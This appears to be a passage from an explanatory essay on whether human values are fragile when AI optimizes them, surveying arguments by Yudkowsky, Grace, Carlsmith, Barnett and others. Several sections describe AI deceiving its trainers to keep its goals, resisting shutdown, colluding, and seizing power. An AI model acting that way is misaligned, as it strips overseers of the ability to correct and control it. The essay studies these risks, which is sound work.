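The number ε is one of many ways to measure the distance between two value systems. In an earlier discussion of Grace's doubts, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that two value systems that seem almost the same to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and that two that seem very different may be close. He added that nobody knows which measure is relevant, and that value is certainly fragile on many of the mathematically simple ones. Yudkowsky's example of the 1,000-byte specification measures distance by length of text. On that measure, a perfect specification with a stray minus sign in front is almost perfect, but a maximizer given it would seek the worst possible future.

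Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also measure an objective's accuracy, but in bits of information about what the AI's designer wants. They study fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, and give conditions under which a very capable AI needs an impractically large number of bits to avoid catastrophe. By catastrophe they mean, roughly, doing much worse than an AI that knows nothing and acts at random. For example, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world, while an untrained one would probably fall over. Under the same conditions, an AI with the right amount of capability is both safe and useful, even though its objective is no more accurate.

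Whether an error is small can also depend on what it is compared with. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states: a waiting state worth nothing, an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, and a goal state with a large reward. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and then it returns to the waiting state, which takes a long time to leave. If the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

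Now suppose the specification treats the intermediate state as slightly good in itself and gives it 5 points instead of −1. The agent then stays there forever to collect 5 points per step. By the true values it gets −1 per step, the worst possible average. The error of 6 points is small compared with the reward of 100 but large compared with 0.97. The 2ε bound still holds, but it allows a loss of 12 points per step when the best and worst policies differ by only about 2.

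Turner thought that even an agreed measure of distance would not be enough, because the sensitivity he had in mind also depends on how the values are used to steer the future. One alternative to a maximizer is a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the options with the highest scores. In the earlier example of a million outcomes, with the same error in the specification, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has 10,000 candidates, so it picks the worthless outcome once in 10,000 tries on average, while a maximizer picks it every time. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the quantilizer's average result is still above 99.

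Wentworth replied that the question is more useful if it doesn't depend on a particular story about how AI will develop. He proposed treating any such story as a limit on which states of the world are reachable. One can then ask for which errors the reachable state that is best by the wrong values is also nearly the best by the right ones. Turner liked this formulation but didn't know whether it would lead to good theorems. It seems to cover most of what Turner had in mind. It doesn't cover the quantilizer, which usually doesn't choose the worthless outcome even though it could reach it as easily as the maximizer could.

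### Fragile to one another

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes the strength of optimization in the claim that value is fragile. As he defines it, the claim is that if any two agents' values differ slightly on reflection (after each has worked out a consistent set of values that it endorses), a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will by default have quite low value by the other's. Another claim is that similar people would reach different values on reflection, and either could be true without the other.

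The intensity of optimization matters because of what alignment researchers call extremal Goodhart, which Carlsmith discusses in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). True value and a slightly wrong substitute may be correlated among familiar options but not in the much larger space that a powerful optimizer searches. If the correlation disappears completely there, a top score on the substitute is no evidence of true value, and you should expect about as much value as in a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. A uniform small error wouldn't break it, so the argument works only if errors grow among unfamiliar options. He also thinks that how much optimization it takes to ruin the outcome depends on the values. Even mild optimization for paperclips produces little that people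 want, but it is less clear how hard an AI would have to optimize for slightly odd concepts of helpfulness and honesty before the results became terrible.

This argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse endless bliss or life in an experience machine, and if they still did so on reflection, they would be like paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might even split into factions that disagree slightly about the best kind of pleasure and see each other's ideal futures as worthless. Taken far enough, the argument implies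 that you shouldn't trust yourself after reading a book that changed your mind.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would, and he suggests we may learn something about how far fragility holds for AI from the cases where it doesn't hold between people. He also notes that people have mostly lived together without finding out what any of them would do with total control. On this view, much of the alignment problem is about the balance of power, though he adds that a balance among agents who all want worthless things would be no comfort. One reader went further and argued that if adding powerful agents with different values to the world were always bad for you, ordinary population growth would be too, and it doesn't seem to be.

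Jenner and Treutlein's distinction explains some of the difference between people and badly specified AI, since nobody wants hacked sensors, but it doesn't explain the utilitarians' disagreement. They agree about giving to charity and not stealing, yet disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy. Judged by each other's values, their errors are concentrated in the kind of future that a powerful optimizer could bring about.

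### Worse than nothing

A future with almost nothing of value is about as bad as an empty universe, but a future full of suffering would be worse. Brian Tomasik, who runs the website Reducing Suffering, argues that a near miss could cause more suffering than a complete miss. A paperclip maximizer has no particular reason to create minds like ours, but an AI that almost shares human values might create enormous numbers of them. If people told it to fill the universe with happy creatures and its idea of a happy mind was slightly wrong, the creatures might have severe depression or anxiety. The stray minus sign would be much worse, because the AI would then aim for suffering instead of causing it by accident.

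If this is right, the risk from near misses is close to zero when nobody works on alignment, rises as the work begins to succeed, and falls back to zero only if it succeeds completely. Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, is unsure whether a near-miss AI would cause more suffering overall than a paperclip maximizer. A paperclip maximizer might run painful simulations for its own purposes without restraint, whereas a near-miss AI might have learned to avoid at least the worst kinds of agony. The near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer minds that can suffer.

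## Whether learned values and correctable systems escape the argument

Yudkowsky's examples describe a list of values with an item missing, but AI developers no longer write such lists. They train neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, adjust them with feedback, and keep adjusting them after release. Fragility would matter much less if training captured human values without major omissions, or if people could fix the remaining mistakes in time.

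### Faces without noses

Grace compared values with human faces, which she wrote could also be called fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. A child drawing from memory forgets the nose, just as an adult listing values from memory forgets boredom, but she argued that image models rarely make that kind of mistake. She showed eight unselected computer-generated portraits from the website This Person Does Not Exist. Almost none of the faces on the site were oddly shaped, let alone missing a nose, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She guessed that writing values down had seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered Yudkowsky's conclusion without revising it for deep learning.

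Nate Soares of MIRI replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant that an AI can recognize faces and still give its highest score to something that doesn't look like a face.

One reader took up the challenge with StyleGAN2, the type of model behind the website. It turns a list of random numbers into a face. The numbers follow a bell curve centered on zero, so the most probable input is all zeros. The reader tried that input and got a normal human face.

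Another reader thought this was the wrong test. StyleGAN2 trains two networks, a generator that produces faces and a discriminator that scores how real they look. The reader with the normal face had sampled a typical face from the generator, but Soares was asking for the image with the highest possible score. When people search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. Similarly, the most probable essay is no use to someone who wants a really good one. They need a way to score essays that stays reliable even when a writer will do anything to score well.

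Grace's defenders answered that image generators don't work by maximizing a discriminator's score, so future AI might not work that way either. They added that an image designed to maximally excite the human brain's face detector might look just as monstrous.

Grace's evidence supports her point well, since the trained models do include the nose. But it is of little help in predicting what happens under a search for the highest score. Such a search would find even a single image that the discriminator wildly overrated, just as a maximizer picks the one outcome with a wrongly high score. Jenner and Treutlein argued that developers will need searches like this because an AI has no examples of superhuman performance to imitate.

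### Knowing and caring

An AI could also describe human values perfectly without caring about them. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much of the problem is getting an AI to care, and about what he used to say on this.

Much of the argument concerns Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008). Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that engineers train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky had said that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human and wouldn't mistake molecular smiley faces for human happiness.

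Yudkowsky answered with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classifies 100 new photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The photographers took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network has learned to recognize clouds.

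Any set of examples fits more than one rule. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. The rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others. If the training data contains no molecular smileys, it doesn't rule out counting them as smiles. New technology can also raise questions that old data doesn't answer. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece wouldn't help an AI decide whether to switch off life support for someone with severe brain damage.

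The counting part of this argument now looks weak, because networks learn sensible rules far more often than the number of possible rules would suggest. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games, and a later critic pointed out that AlphaZero learned chess in roughly that way. The tank story still shows that a rule can fit all the available data and fail elsewhere, but researchers have to measure how often this happens.

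Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues should have become more optimistic after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. He focused on the problem of producing an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and thought GPT-4 was on the way to solving it about as well as an ordinary person could. This problem falls between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

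Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had considered the problem hard. Soares described a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

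In reply, Yudkowsky said that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to put into an AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are nice to have but aren't what the machine lacks. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his old essay about a badly worded wish to save your mother from a burning building. He wrote in the note that the essay is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, and that its example isn't about an AI.

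Both sides have some support for their account of the history. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good", which is close to the problem Barnett had in mind. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected language skills like GPT-4's so early. But the same essay also describes an AI that goes wrong for a reason other than a lack of understanding. In this example, Hibbard succeeds in teaching the AI exactly which human expressions count as smiles. The AI seems to work while it is weak, but once it is strong enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and copies them.

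In the same exchange, one reader suggested that a very short program, which asks GPT-4 what is good, now points to human values. Another answered that a program to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short. A researcher observed that as models improve, every goal becomes easier to point to, including the ones nobody wants, so better models help only if human values become easier to point to relative to the alternatives. There was also some confusion about what "human values" meant. GPT-4 can report what people would say if asked, but Yudkowsky's "metamorals" concern what they would conclude after much more thought.

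A year later, Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly and restated his main point as a claim about behavior, that language models usually do what people mean rather than carrying an instruction to a literal extreme. This is a better argument than the one from GPT-4's answers to ethical questions, because behavior is at least some evidence of what the models are disposed to do. Vojta Kovarik, who sided mostly with MIRI, accepted in the discussion that current models do care about our preferences. He thought the difficulty was getting powerful AI to care robustly, so that it has no competing aims, behaves well in new situations and keeps doing so under much stronger optimization.

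### Correcting mistakes in time

In 2019, Grace argued that an AI's errors need not be permanent. The usual story assumes that one system takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI instead becomes a large part of the economy gradually, people can retrain it, give it different work and build replacements. The outcome then depends on how fast people correct its errors compared with how fast it gains influence.

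Suppose the share of important decisions that AI makes doubles every year, from 1% now to 64% in six years, and that the harm it does is proportional to that share times the size of its remaining errors. If people halve the errors every year, the harm stays constant. If halving them takes two years, the harm is eight times as large after six years. If it takes six months, the harm falls to 1/64 of its current level over the same period.

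Grace thought nobody had done much work on estimating these speeds. She pointed out that the world already has many agents, such as corporations, whose aims don't match human values very well, and that laws and social pressure more or less restrain them. By the time AI's values became permanent, they might be good enough for a wonderful future, though not the best one imaginable.

The most serious reply was that an AI that understands how training works might deceive its trainers, behaving well only to avoid having its goals changed. Training would then no longer push those goals toward human values, so they could be wrong by any amount, and people would think the errors were shrinking when they weren't. Grace accepted in 2022 that such a system's values could be arbitrarily far from the intended ones, but she expected that without deception the gap would be small and would shrink with more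 data.

Another reader worried that advanced AI might be the last good opportunity to get values right. Even if AI improved on today's institutions, any remaining errors in its values could become permanent. The harm would depend on whether those errors are small everywhere or large in one place.

People also disagreed about how much assurance they need. Wentworth compared alignment to designing the world's largest bridge. An engineer wouldn't go ahead just because smaller bridges of the same design had stayed up, so he saw little use in a system that was probably safe but that nobody could check. Other readers answered that a prediction can be right even if nobody can verify it, and that it still matters for deciding what to work on. The bridge comparison is a good argument for testing an AI before giving it irreversible power, but a weaker one against Grace's prediction about systems that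 people can still repair.

Corrigibility would make correction easier even if AI gained influence very quickly. An AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. Turner noted that people would then keep steering the future through the AI. This would satisfy Yudkowsky's original thesis, because humanity itself would be the goal system that inherits human morals.

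### Many agents instead of one

Competition might also keep badly aligned systems in check. Grace noted that particularly evil people mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interest, and that the same incentives could work on AI systems whose values fall outside the human range, though probably less well on more capable ones. A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply developed the idea with a military analogy. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could have done it with far fewer, but no single soldier today can take over a city because other soldiers have modern weapons too. AI systems might likewise keep working for people in an economy where people own most of the property and AI systems help police one another.

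The comparison assumes that the AI systems don't join forces, but copies of one model might do so more easily than soldiers. One of the reply's authors also pointed out that humans could lose control without any system seizing it. They might own the whole economy on paper yet find it increasingly hard to get what they want, for example because AI systems had become too good at persuading them. Carlsmith doubts that a balance among agents who all want worthless things is any comfort, and that doubt applies here too. Competition can stop one set of bad values from winning completely, but people benefit only if they, or systems that serve them, keep a real share of power.

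### Following instructions instead of sharing values

Yudkowsky sets a lower standard for success than exact human values. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think current techniques are on course to meet even that standard.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves an AI with a messy set of strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behavior. They think at least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy, and that a superintelligence would take over the world to get them.

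In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts more of the argument than most critics do. He agrees that value is fragile when an AI optimizes very hard for long-term goals, and that current methods probably can't get such goals exactly right. But he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build that kind of AI. Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if its values are so good that people can safely let it run the future without accepting correction. Carlsmith points out that a sovereign AI would take over the world even if its values were perfect. He wants something closer to a corrigible AI, which would follow instructions and reject "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Carlsmith was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, but wrote only for himself.

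Carlsmith expects this kind of AI to tolerate more error because its most important motives apply to actions rather than to long-term outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. In the same way, the AI would follow its instructions now even if that led to its shutdown and kept it from following any later. A flaw in its concept of obedience would have fewer chances to do damage because the AI wouldn't be searching all possible futures for the one with the most obedience. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which is reliable enough for practical use even though specially altered pictures can fool it when they wouldn't fool a person. The AI's motives would have to work on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable one.

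Carlsmith also doubts that one open-ended drive is enough to make an AI take over. The AI might be fairly content without taking over, averse to the available methods, or afraid of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence could take over with almost no effort or risk, in which case even a weak desire for power would be enough. That assumption is less plausible for moderately capable systems whose options people can restrict, and Carlsmith hopes to use such systems to make later ones safe.

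As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. An AI can't pursue its goals once someone has switched it off, so almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to resist. People will also want AI to achieve difficult things over long periods, and rules against seizing power will make that harder. Suppose an AI could take over the world in 100 ways and 60 of them involve lying. If its designers make it unwilling to lie, it still has 40 left and a motive to look for borderline cases that don't quite count as lies. Carlsmith considers this a real problem. Making AI less alien wouldn't solve it, because it would arise even for an AI with thoroughly human scruples.

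Carlsmith is less impressed by another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that a powerful AI will act as if it were maximizing one consistent utility function because an agent without one can lose out, for instance by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it began. He replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment without keeping the same ones over time. Even if the agent loses something this way, the loss may be too small to matter much, just as charisma and energy seem to do more for people's success than immunity to such trades.

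In the discussion of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky gave a further reason for pessimism. He wrote that corrigibility isn't in the training data as a value because humans don't have that value. A reader objected that people write about corrigibility, and that much of it consists of continuing to do what certain people ask. This shows that a model could learn the concept, but Yudkowsky doubted that the model would adopt it as a value.

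### What current models show

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the book supports its thesis with an analogy to natural selection instead of evidence, and offers no theory that data could refute. Carlsmith sees an important difference between natural selection and training. Selection could not have made humans care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing, early in their training. This doesn't guarantee that they will care about either, but it makes these concepts more likely to shape what they care about.

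Carlsmith finds it notable that fairly basic training methods have produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. He complains that pessimists count incidents such as the erratic behavior of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the scarcity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Models have also deceived people and resisted shutdown. He thinks they mostly did so to finish a task, to serve a recognizable aim such as helpfulness, or because they had slipped into a recognizable character, though some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but some records of models' reasoning struck him as creepy, and he thinks their motives might well look alien if people understood them.

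Models adopt characters, or personas, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* identifies misaligned personas as the main difficulty so far in giving models the right motives. More encouragingly, it also reports that training a model purely to predict text has continued to produce a predictor rather than an agent, even as models have grown much larger. The bad personas found so far have been easy to recognize. One reader expected this to continue because models draw their personas from human writing, which contains no real examples of a misaligned superintelligence to imitate. This argument is more reassuring about what models learn from text than about what they might learn from later training that rewards results.

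All this evidence comes from systems that people can still overrule. Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the behavior that matters most is different in kind from the behavior seen so far, and he agrees that AI must behave safely the first time it has a real chance to go rogue. He is more hopeful than they are that it would, but he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AI systems turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange drives. If people have to depend on early systems this way, he wants them to move to a safer arrangement as quickly as they can.
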